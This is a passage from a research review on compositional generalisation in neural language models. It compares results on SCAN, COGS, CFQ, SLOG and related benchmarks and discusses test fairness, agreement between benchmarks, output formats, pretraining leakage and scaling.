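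English has many constructions that these datasets lack, such as possessives ("the cat's owner"), compound nouns ("a fire engine") and determiners like "every". Moisio and colleagues think it plausible that the gap between lexical and structural generalisation becomes insignificant for Transformers trained on real text. They did not train any models on real text, and they used only small Transformers with one set of training settings per experiment. They also don't claim that enough diversity would make a Transformer perfectly systematic, since accuracy usually levels off below 100 per cent.

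### Whether the test is fair

Another response to the failures on COGS is that the test is too demanding. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal standard of fairness, under which a training set is fair if a simple learner can use it to solve the whole task. This learner knows how each sentence divides into parts and sees the correct value of every part during training. It records in a table what each operation returns for each input.

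Their example uses logical sentences, in which "not" reverses a truth value and a second operation, written here as "same", leaves it unchanged:

```
training                       test
true implies same false        true implies not true
true implies not false         true implies same true
false implies not true         false implies not false
false implies same true        false implies same false
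```

The split is fair even though no test sentence occurs in training, because the training sentences show the results of applying "not" and "same" to both truth values and "implies" to all four pairs of values. The learner can work out "true implies not true" by looking up "not true", which gives false, and then "true implies false". But fair data don't guarantee success. When Geiger and colleagues built fair datasets for natural language inference, standard neural models still failed, and only models designed for the task did well.

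Under this standard, it is fair to test "hedgehog" as an object, because other simple noun phrases with the same form of meaning occur there in training. It is not fair to test "the cake on the plate" as a subject, because the rule that joins subjects to verbs never receives a phrase with that form of meaning. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar and colleagues call this difference fundamental and the structural test ill-posed. As Moisio and colleagues describe it, they offer three kinds of evidence:

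- Lexical tests become harder when the tested word behaves less like others of its class in training.
- The structural test becomes easier when some of its sentences are in the training data.
- Pretrained models, which have met the structure in ordinary text, have no trouble with it.

Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that particular structural tests are harder than particular lexical ones. The results from pretrained models are also less consistent than they seem, because T5 almost always failed on such sentences in SLOG's original notation.

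They also point out that Geiger and colleagues introduce their condition as sufficient for fairness but later treat it as a minimal requirement. They accept that it is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because people can understand a sentence with a long, elaborate subject of a kind they have never met. But an adult reader has met far more kinds of noun phrase than COGS contains, so people's success doesn't show that three kinds should be enough.

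The rise from 2 to 73 per cent on modified subjects is a better answer. Adjectives and relative clauses in the training data don't make the test fair in the formal sense, because a learner could still conclude that any noun phrase can be a subject except one with a prepositional phrase. That rule would fit every training sentence, yet the models increasingly followed the general rule. A model can therefore succeed even when the training data don't rule out every alternative, as long as its inductive bias favours the right rule.

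Lexical tests also depend on what the learner treats as alike. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) measures this on COGS without training a model, by checking which test sentences the training set covers when certain differences are ignored. If the learner treats argument positions as equivalent, the training set covers at least 99.8 per cent of the sentences in which a familiar word, such as "hedgehog", moves to a new position. The five categories with words seen only in isolation also require the learner to treat words of the same class as interchangeable, which brings coverage to 100 per cent. The remaining gaps come mainly from unsupported sentence structures. Lexical and structural tests therefore both require assumptions that go beyond the training examples, so the difference between them looks less fundamental.

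### Why compound divergence can rise with accuracy

Accuracy on CFQ fell as compound divergence rose, so Keysers and colleagues suggested that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. In the extended SCAN experiments, however, accuracy rose with compound divergence. The average correlation between the two was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the withheld item.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Half of the test commands are "walk twice" and half are "jump twice", while the training set contains either two verbs or ten in equal shares. Only "walk twice" occurs in both training and test data, so it is the only term in the sum:

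```
two verbs:   1 − 0.5^0.1 · 0.5^0.9 = 0.50
ten verbs:   1 − 0.1^0.1 · 0.5^0.9 = 0.57
```

The divergence is higher with ten verbs because "walk twice" makes up a smaller share of the training data. This happens even though the test is the same and the model has more evidence about how verbs combine with "twice".

In CFQ, a higher divergence mostly means that the test questions contain more combinations absent from training, whereas in the SCAN variants it means that the training data contain more material absent from the test. Moisio and colleagues consider the measure too vague for general use because it does not distinguish the two cases. Their result doesn't overturn the one on CFQ, because the MCD splits keep the frequencies of individual elements almost equal, while adding dozens of invented verbs changes those frequencies as well. Compound divergence can still be informative for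 comparing splits that keep these frequencies almost equal.

### Programs that do the same thing

A combination can also look new without requiring new behaviour. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this with short programs that apply several functions to a string of letters. One function sorts the letters, one keeps only the vowels and one returns the most common letter. If the most common letter is a vowel, these two programs give the same result:

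```
keep vowels → most common letter → sort
most common letter → keep vowels → sort
```

The researchers call such programs composition-equivalent. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can get the test program right by treating it like the training program, without working out what the individual functions do in the new order.

They trained small Transformers with three layers to predict the final output directly. For programs with six functions, they varied the share of test programs that had an equivalent in training:

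| Test programs with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

A one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same pattern after fine-tuning. In another dataset, where each function replaces letters according to a random table and no two programs are equivalent, the small models scored zero on new programs of two to six functions. Similar models that learned to write out each intermediate result were almost perfect on these programs.

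In the experiment, two programs count as equivalent if they give the same output for as little as 1 per cent of inputs. This definition is so loose that removing all equivalents from training also removes many programs that are merely similar. But a strict definition misses useful overlap. When programs had to agree on 95 per cent of inputs, models scored 84 per cent on a test that supposedly contained no equivalents.

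SCAN also has equivalent commands. For example, "walk opposite right" and "turn right and walk right" both produce two right turns and a walk. These equivalences probably don't explain the benefit of type diversity, because they don't depend on how many invented constructions are in the training data. They also can't explain success on "jump", since no composed command in training produces the JUMP action.

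Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which describes how well the training data show each function in the positions where the test uses it. They measure the mismatch at each position and average over positions:

```
mismatch at one position = Σ q · ln(q / p)

sort comes first in 90% of training programs and 10% of test programs:
0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 1.76
```

Here p is a function's share of that position in the training data, and q is its share in the test data. The example assumes that one other function fills the position in the remaining programs. The mismatch would be zero if p and q were equal.

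Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, including for models that wrote out intermediate results. It fell faster on the dataset with equivalent programs, possibly because such programs encourage shortcuts that stop working when functions change position. The COGS training data has an extreme case of poor coverage, since prepositional phrases never occur in the subject. The experiments with noun phrases show that related constructions can partly compensate for this, a possibility Pruthi and colleagues did not test.

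Finally, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems. The model became much more accurate on new programs when the fine-tuning data contained other programs for the same problem, and only slightly more accurate when it did not. The pattern remained when they replaced function names with random strings, so the model was not just recognising the names. But the programs also differ in length, structure and libraries, and the contents of the pretraining data are largely unknown, so the researchers do not claim that equivalence is the only reason for the gain.

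## Why do gains on one generalisation test often fail to appear on another?

MLC nearly solves SCAN's add-jump split but gets nothing right on the structural categories of COGS, because its training episodes give it practice with new words but not new structures. If generalisation tests all measured one ability, such gaps would be rare, and a model that beat its rivals on one test would usually beat them on the others. Researchers have tested this by comparing the same models' rankings on different tests, and by checking whether a method that succeeded on one test also works on another.

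### How closely the tests agree

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained six models on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. Four of the splits are random and the other 14 test some form of generalisation. T5 and BART were pretrained, while the Transformer and the two LSTMs were not. The sixth model, Neural-BTG, is designed for compositional generalisation and combines a grammar-based parser with a sequence-to-sequence model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the splits, averaged over three to five runs.

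| Model | COGS | SCAN, add jump | SCAN, MCD1 | GeoQuery, new query patterns | Spider, new query patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 24.6 | 91.0 | 39.6 |
| BART | 78.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 77.1 | 21.6 |
| Transformer | 56.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 56.7 | 4.6 |
| LSTM, one direction | 21.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 46.5 | 1.0 |
| LSTM, both directions | 14.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 55.9 | 2.2 |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 53.5 | 1.9 |

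T5 and BART score close to each other on COGS but almost 95 points apart on SCAN's "jump" split. BART can learn SCAN, since it scored 99.1 per cent on the random split and 63.1 per cent when "turn left" was the isolated command. Neural-BTG does about as well as the other unpretrained models on GeoQuery but almost completely fails on COGS. Its failures are weak evidence about generalisation, however, because it also scored only 68.8 per cent on familiar COGS sentences and 12.3 per cent on SCAN's random split.

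To measure agreement between two splits, Sun and colleagues used concurrence, the correlation between two tests' scores over the same set of models. The measure comes from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021). They calculated it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which takes the models two at a time and asks whether both tests put them in the same order. Six models make 15 pairs. With the averages in the table, the calculation looks like this:

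```
τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

COGS and SCAN MCD1:   (7 − 8) / 15   = −0.07
GeoQuery and Spider:  (15 − 0) / 15  = 1
```

Sun and colleagues report a concurrence of 0.74 for the GeoQuery and Spider splits in the table, presumably because they compared individual runs, in which models with similar scores can swap ranks. This variation limits how high concurrence can be. Concurrence averaged 0.76 when they compared a split with itself using runs with different random seeds, but only 0.22 between different splits. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.22 means that two tests agree on the better of two models 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high concurrence.

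Some of those ten pairs compare an ordinary random split with one that withholds combinations. GeoQuery's random split agreed more closely with Spider's split of new query patterns (0.84) than GeoQuery's own split of new query patterns did. High agreement can therefore reflect how well the models write database queries in general rather than how well they handle new combinations.

In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, agreement was higher between human-written datasets (0.54 on average) than between artificial ones (0.22), and lowest between a human-written and an artificial dataset (0.19). *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* also found strong agreement among human-written tests when it compared 20 modelling approaches on 32 question-answering benchmarks. But the higher agreement in Sun and colleagues' comparison could come from a shared task rather than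 human authorship. The human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, both ask for database queries and are split using the same four strategies, whereas the artificial ones, SCAN and COGS, are quite different tasks.

Test difficulty does not explain the disagreement, because the average score on two splits was almost uncorrelated with their concurrence (0.03). The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Sun and colleagues left out the specialised systems that score highest on SCAN because they considered those systems too narrow for the study, and they did not include any meta-learning or data augmentation. Their results mostly describe general-purpose models from 2022 or earlier, and no replication with newer ones seems to have appeared. Direct tests are therefore needed to show whether a particular remedy works elsewhere.

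### From SCAN to other tasks

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) tested CGPS, an architecture that had succeeded on SCAN, on the MCD splits of SCAN and CFQ. CGPS represents each word of a command in two ways. One representation does not depend on context and supplies the output symbol, such as JUMP for "jump". The other uses the surrounding words to determine when to output that symbol. A new verb should therefore fit into any familiar command. The table compares the scores of CGPS and general-purpose models, in per cent. The T5 models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

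| Model | Add jump | Around right | SCAN length | SCAN MCD | CFQ MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Smallest T5, no pretraining | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| Smallest T5 | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Largest T5 | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |

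CGPS almost solves SCAN's add-jump split, but on CFQ it scores about half as high as an LSTM with attention. Furrer and colleagues expected only a small benefit on CFQ, because a model can solve few of its questions just by swapping one word for another. This does not explain why CGPS did worse than models without its special mechanism. They also searched for new settings for CFQ, so the low score did not come from simply reusing the SCAN ones.

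The neural shuffle-exchange network, an architecture meant for learning algorithms, scored 98.3 per cent on a random split of SCAN but zero on the splits that withhold a particular word or combination from training. On CFQ it reached only 56.6 per cent on a random split, so it did poorly on that task even when no combinations were deliberately withheld.

The gains from pretraining transferred better, with T5 improving on both SCAN's "jump" split and CFQ. But on SCAN's length split, pretraining lowered the smallest model's score from 19.4 to 10.9 per cent, and the largest model scored 2 per cent.

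Two other systems had already solved SCAN's length split, but Furrer and colleagues did not try them on CFQ because both would have needed substantial changes. Data augmentation methods also have a mixed record. CSL nearly solved SCAN and COGS but could not find a usable grammar for CFQ. GECA worked well on "jump", but Furrer and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues got largely negative results when they applied it to gSCAN.

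### From SCAN to translation

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, asked whether improvements on SCAN help with a practical task. Convolutional networks, whose layers combine only neighbouring words, do fairly well on add-jump. To make Transformers more like these networks, the researchers added a gate, a learned number in each layer that controls how much attention contributes, and combined it with three ways of favouring nearby words. The table gives accuracy on "jump" in per cent and the BLEU score for German-to-English translation, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

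| Transformer | SCAN, add jump | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 34.64 |
| With gate | 17.2 | 34.28 |
| Gate, convolution in place of self-attention | 25.7 | 33.44 |
| Gate, attention limited to nearby words | 33.6 | 34.32 |
| Gate, learned weight for each distance | 43.0 | 34.66 |

Every change improved the SCAN score, but none brought a real improvement in translation, except that the version with learned weights helped when training data were scarce. It raised BLEU by 3.6 to 13.1 per cent over the ordinary Transformer when translating between English and either Nepali or Sinhala. The absolute gains were small, and the largest was from 4.43 to 5.01 for English to Nepali. The version limited to nearby words did worse than the ordinary Transformer in all four directions, although its score on "jump" was ten times higher. The SCAN score was therefore a poor predictor of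 which change would help translation.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a translation test that resembles add-jump. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response) and "réponse spécifique" (specific response). In the training data, "response" appeared with only one of the test adjectives, "specific", and they then tested the models on sentences with "new response". They withheld combinations like this for eight nouns from a training set of about 1.5 million sentence pairs. The ordinary Transformer often dropped the adjective or replaced it with a synonym that goes on the familiar side of the noun. The version with learned weights produced both the right noun and the right adjective 14 per cent more often.

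This gain did carry over, perhaps because both tests put a word known from one construction into another. The score measures that ability imperfectly, though, because it counts a synonym as an error even when the word order is right.

### An artificial test that agrees with a human-written one

Artificial and human-written tests can agree. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) studied bAbI, a set of artificial stories with questions about them. For example, "John moved to the park. Then he went to the kitchen" might be followed by a question about where John is. Each original task tests a few skills, such as working out who "he" refers to or keeping track of an object. Tamari and colleagues kept the original training stories but wrote new test stories that combine these skills.

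They compared the results with those on SQuAD, a widely used set of questions people wrote about short passages. The comparison covered the same 20 modelling approaches as *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, half of them pretrained. The correlations below are Pearson's r, which uses the scores, not just their order.

| Test stories | Correlation with SQuAD |
|---|---|
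| Original tasks | −0.40 to 0.08 |
| Combinations of skills from two tasks | 0.48 |
| Combinations of skills from seven tasks | 0.92 |

The original tasks were too easy to rank the models, because models with and without pretraining often scored 100 per cent. On the combinations from seven tasks, the pretrained RoBERTa scored 57.7 per cent, while BiDAF, an older model without pretraining, scored 30.5 per cent.

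The gap between pretrained and unpretrained models may explain part of the agreement, since pretraining also helps a great deal on SQuAD, but it cannot explain all of it. Kendall's τ for the seven-task test was 0.78. Of the 190 pairs among 20 models, 100 pair a pretrained model with an unpretrained one. If the tests agreed on all of these and only by chance on the rest, τ would be about 100/190, or 0.53. The tests must therefore also agree to some extent within each group.

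The result shows that an artificial test can rank models much as a human-written one does, but not that compositional tests agree with each other, because SQuAD does not withhold combinations from training. Both tests also consist of questions about a passage, so they are more alike than SCAN and translation are.

### The same label for different tests

Gains on one test can fail to appear on another partly because the tests involve different kinds of novelty. The largest T5 scored 98.3 per cent on SCAN's "jump" commands but 2.0 per cent on its longer ones, so the difference cannot come from the model or the language. An average over several categories can also hide such differences, as it did for the cellular automaton, which got some question patterns entirely right and others entirely wrong.

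Matching the kind of novelty is not enough to make tests agree, however. Sun and colleagues found an average concurrence of 0.38 between different kinds of split of the same dataset, and 0.32 between the same kind of split of different datasets. The two figures are too close to establish which matters more, but both are far below the 0.76 that a split reaches with itself. Length splits agreed especially poorly:

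| Length splits compared | Concurrence |
|---|---|
| COGS and GeoQuery | 0.54 |
| COGS and Spider | 0.26 |
| GeoQuery and Spider | 0.23 |
| SCAN and COGS | 0.01 |
| SCAN and Spider | 0.01 |
| SCAN and GeoQuery | −0.09 |

Lexical generalisation also varies between tests. *Jump to better conclusions* reports an English–French translation experiment in which the invented adjective "daxy" appeared in the training data only in the sentence "I am daxy". A GRU network correctly translated 70.8 per cent of the test sentences containing "daxy". On SCAN's add-jump split, GRUs from the same study scored 12.5 per cent. Both tests require the model to use a word in new sentences after seeing it in one short example. The difference may arise because the translation data contain many other adjectives, whereas SCAN has only a few other verbs, but the experiment did not test this.

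### Methods that suit one grammar

Specialised methods may also fail elsewhere because their inductive bias suits the grammar of a single benchmark. *Jump to better conclusions* points out that a model can do well on SCAN by translating the command one word at a time, because each action depends little on the actions already written. When the study reversed the task, so that the model turned actions into commands, scores differed from those on SCAN, most in the "jump" and "turn left" experiments.

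CGPS relies on a similar correspondence between words and output symbols, which CFQ lacks. Take the question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", where M0 to M3 stand for names. The query repeats the verb's meaning for every combination of person and film:

```
M0 directed M2 . M1 directed M2 . M0 directed M3 . M1 directed M3
```

CFQ queries contain symbols, such as SELECT, that don't correspond to any word in the question. CGPS assumes that every output symbol comes from an input word, so Furrer and colleagues had to add symbols to the start of each question.

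The mismatch is a plausible reason for the low score, but this comparison does not prove it, because SCAN and CFQ differ in many other ways. Furrer and colleagues also wrote the queries in a shorter form that stays closer to the question:

```
{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}
```

The largest T5 improved only from 40.9 to 42.1 per cent with this form, well within the margin of error. Running CGPS on the shorter form would test the explanation more directly. The explanation is clearer for CSL, whose rules cannot easily express such repetition.

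### How the answer is written

The effect of the output format is better established, because researchers can change the format without changing the sentences or their meanings. Wu and colleagues did this for COGS in *ReCOGS*, training an LSTM and a Transformer from scratch with 20 random seeds per condition.

COGS represents each variable with three separate symbols, an x, an underscore and a number. Wu and colleagues removed the x and the underscore because they are the same every time. The Transformer's accuracy on names used as objects rose from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent when the names had appeared only as subjects in training, and from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent when they had appeared only in isolation. They argue that the model learns from the original format to write an x after a comma, since an x follows a comma 44,846 times in the training data, while the most common name, Emma, does so only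 4,279 times.

Removing more symbols did not always help. Removing the parentheses as well raised the LSTM's accuracy on isolated names as subjects from 69.0 to 88.1 per cent, but also removing the commas lowered it to 65.4. None of these deletions significantly affected accuracy on the structural categories.

Longer test sentences also require position numbers that never occur in the training outputs. A model learns a vector for each symbol, but the vector for an unseen number keeps its random starting value.

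Wu and colleagues supplied the missing numbers by joining existing training examples into longer ones, without nesting any phrase more deeply. With up to 3,072 added examples, both models improved greatly on deeper nesting and surpassed the best published scores. This shows that unseen numbers and positions caused much of the failure on COGS. However, Transformers did badly on deeper nesting in SLOG even when the correct output was within the lengths seen in training, so output length does not explain every failure on new depths.

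Position numbers also affect how models handle modified subjects. In training, prepositional phrases appear only in objects, so their symbols always go with fairly high numbers and never come first after the semicolon. They must come first in the correct answer for "The cake on the table burned", but none of the ordinary models produced answers with this pattern.

To separate the numbering from the structure, Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence and added the filler word "um" to others:

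```
The box in the tent Emma was um um lended.
```

The box is still the thing being lent, but its prepositional phrase now has low numbers. The table shows percentage accuracy on prepositional phrases in the subject.

| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Objects moved, and "um" added | 8.7 | 20.5 |

Numbering and word order are therefore part of the problem, but these changes still leave about four-fifths of the Transformer's answers wrong. The 2026 replication by Moisio and colleagues indicates that type diversity better explains the larger gains from participial phrases. The replication's own format changes, combined with scoring that ignores conjunct order, raised accuracy on modified subjects only from 0.0 to 2.1 per cent without additional training data.

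A change of format can also alter which model looks better. The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, combines the changes above, except for the participial phrases, and replaces position numbers with random ones. On modified subjects, the LSTM scores 13.4 per cent and the Transformer 4.5, whereas both score zero on the original COGS. When Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers but kept the other changes, both models did significantly better overall. The original numbering therefore makes some parts of COGS harder and others easier, because it gives the model the order in which to write the variables.

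### The choice of words

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary by replacing words in COGS, GeoQuery and SCAN's turn-left split with meaningless strings of letters. The required generalisation stayed the same, but the ranking of the models changed. Concurrence between the original and reworded versions was about 0.60 for COGS, 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and only 0.23 to 0.29 for SCAN. The pretrained models lost much of their accuracy and the others did not, which suggests that familiarity with the original words had helped the pretrained ones.

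It is less certain that controlling the vocabulary would make tests agree. When Sun and colleagues reworded some splits, average concurrence among them fell from 0.49 to 0.41. Without SCAN, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66, but that is a small change for a comparison of six models.

### Different results from the same training

Even with the same model, data and format, two training runs can generalise differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the inference dataset MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary MNLI examples, but scores ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent on recognising that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Min and colleagues reduced this kind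 of error by adding sentences with subject and object swapped. Because runs vary so much, a comparison based on a single run of each method could easily give the wrong result.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data allow many solutions that are equally attractive to a network with a weak inductive bias. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), fits this account. The runs that used syntax and those that relied mostly on shared words ended up in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Chance seems to have led the runs to different strategies rather than to slightly better or worse versions of the same one.

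Random variation between runs also affects how well benchmarks agree. BART's score of 63.1 per cent on SCAN's turn-left split has a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. But if this variation were the only cause of disagreement, results on different splits would agree about as well as repeated runs on the same split.

### Tuning to the benchmark

Researchers also often choose methods and settings by their results on particular benchmarks, which may favour choices that work only there. Conklin and colleagues used a sample of the COGS generalisation set to choose settings, and Chaabouni and colleagues reported SCAN scores for the settings that did best on the test commands. The highest overall COGS score listed in *ReCOGS*, 88 per cent, came from a system tuned on data from the generalisation categories.

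Researchers don't know how much this contributes to failures on other tests. The Transformer limited to nearby words improved on SCAN but got worse at translation. Overfitting to SCAN could explain this, but so could an inductive bias that suits SCAN's grammar, even if nobody had tuned the settings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could tune the same method once with access to the first benchmark's test set and once without, then compare both versions on a second benchmark.

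As a simpler precaution, Chaabouni and colleagues recommend rejecting any change that improves a model's SCAN score but makes it worse at an ordinary task. Only the version with learned weights for each distance passed this check on German–English translation, and only that version beat the ordinary Transformer in all four translation directions when training data were scarce.

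## Do large pretrained models still need these methods?

Most of the evidence on meta-learning, structured architectures and data augmentation comes from small models, for which researchers know every training sentence. Nobody has as complete a view of a large language model's pretraining data, so it is much harder to test one on a structure that is certain to be new. Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on COGS, SLOG or a similar controlled test of language structure, so it is unknown whether they share small models' failures on modified subjects or deep nesting. However, experiments on open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters show that newer versions of these methods still help with other kinds of task.

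### What pretraining already contains

COGS can test whether a model generalises "hedgehog" to object position only if the word never appeared there in the model's training data. This is easy to guarantee for a model trained on COGS alone. But T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly include sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. T5 may then answer correctly because of those sentences rather than by generalising. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

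Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to control for pretraining exposure by replacing the test words in COGS, an experiment that Sun and colleagues later extended. In one version, they used made-up strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In the other, they added new tokens to T5's vocabulary. They then fine-tuned T5 on the altered training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of string.

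| Test words | All new combinations | Lexical categories only | Same words in familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Made-up strings | 64 to 69 | 74 to 80 | 70 to 78 |
| New tokens, random starting vectors | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New tokens, averaged starting vectors | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. The result for made-up strings is less clear, because the last column shows that T5 did no better on these strings in familiar positions than in new ones. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the strings themselves. With new tokens, accuracy was much lower in new positions than in familiar ones, which shows that the combination was also difficult.

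However, new tokens may put pretrained models at a special disadvantage, because the tokens' starting vectors were not learned with the rest of the model. A small version of T5 scored 75 per cent with new tokens when Kim and colleagues trained it on COGS from scratch, but only 28 per cent after full pretraining. The experiments therefore show that familiar words raise the score, but they don't give one corrected figure for how well T5 generalises.

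Exposure to the test combinations is also unlikely to explain all of pretraining's benefit. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on program code, significantly improved results on SCAN and COGS. Such data would contain few English sentences like those in the tests, so the models must have gained something more general. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse.

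Replacing words with invented ones cannot hide a sentence's structure from a pretrained model. Ordinary English has many subjects with prepositional phrases, so the pretraining text contains the pattern in "The bahufowu on the plate burned" even if it does not contain the noun. To withhold the pattern, researchers would have to remove it from the pretraining text and train a large model from scratch. However, exposure to a structure does not guarantee success, since T5 and LLaMA failed on many SLOG categories despite their pretraining.

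Published statements about modified subjects also seem to conflict. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, says that no current model makes any progress on the hard COGS task it studies. Moisio and colleagues cite it as evidence that pretrained models have no trouble with that task. Both statements can be true if the first refers only to models that learn the task from COGS.

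The same problem affects CLIP models, which match images with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues ask whether rising benchmark scores reflect success on new bindings, such as a familiar colour on a different object, or on bindings already in the training data. They used an artificial dataset to control which bindings appeared in training, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the test bindings became less familiar.

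### When scale is enough

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes early experiments on model size, published by Qiu and colleagues in 2022, that tested semantic parsing on new combinations. After fine-tuning, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. When the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, accuracy rose with size, but smaller fine-tuned models were still more accurate.

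Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report a more favourable result, though mainly for plain feedforward networks on artificial tasks. They built each task from a few modules, which are matrices of numbers, and added these together to make a small network for the model to imitate:

```
y = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)
```

Here x is the input, Θₖ is the matrix of module k, and zₖ is the module's strength in this task. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. The model receives x and a description of the task, and must produce y. Choosing three of 16 modules gives 560 sets, so the researchers could train on some tasks and test on others.

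Accuracy on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with the size of the network. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the best networks accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether the task description listed the modules, named them in a sentence or consisted of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

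Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate any task family of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more capacity. The proof does not show that training will find such a compact network.

Their result depends on what the training tasks cover. Every module has to appear, and no group of modules may appear only with its own members. If modules 1 to 8 occur only with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, different task families fit the training data equally well but differ on tasks that mix the two groups. Similarly, two rules about modified nouns fit the COGS training set. Accuracy also fell when a few modules were rare. In experiments on images, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found that the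 diversity of the data matters more than its amount, which fits the findings on type diversity in language.

This is only indirect evidence about language structure. In the main experiments the modules are always added together, so a new task is a new selection of parts in a familiar arrangement. That is closer to using a known word in a new sentence than to nesting phrases more deeply. With real text, researchers also don't know what the modules are, so they can't check whether the training data meet the conditions.

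When a network generalised well, a linear classifier could identify the chosen modules from its hidden layers, a finding that could still help with models whose training data are unknown. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship in four image generators, which composed scenes more successfully when their hidden layers clearly represented the requested parts.

### Combining two grammatical operations

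A more direct test of structure comes from Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rewrite English sentences using ten grammatical operations, such as making a sentence passive or turning it into a question. Some examples apply two operations in a row:

```
start:     The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot.
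passive:   The makeup was applied for the photoshoot by the artist.
question:  Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?
```

Each letter in the prompt stands for an operation, so "A+B" asks for two. The model was trained on A with B and B with C, for example, and then tested on A with C. The researchers fine-tuned one version on examples that showed the intermediate sentence, produced by the first operation, and another on examples that did not. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. In the rows for pairs, the test includes the intermediate sentence.

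| Test | Intermediate sentences in fine-tuning | No intermediate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Practised pair | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| New pair | 4.9 | 8.5 |

Without the intermediate sentence in the test, both versions scored zero even on practised pairs, so we can infer little from their zeros on new pairs. Scores were higher on a more lenient measure based on shared words, but it hardly measures structure, because "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" contain the same words.

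Llama 3 failed to combine two operations it had learned under new labels. The final structure was probably not unfamiliar, since pretraining must have included many passive questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model partly treats a practised pair as one longer operation. If so, it learns the label "A+B" as a whole, which doesn't help with "A+C".

The dataset contained only eight kinds of pair, with about 500 examples of each, and the test used two new pairs. More kinds of pair might help, as more verbs did on SCAN, but the experiment did not vary the number of kinds. The experiment also leaves open how Llama 3 would respond to a request in plain English. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

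### Rewarding the solution to the whole problem

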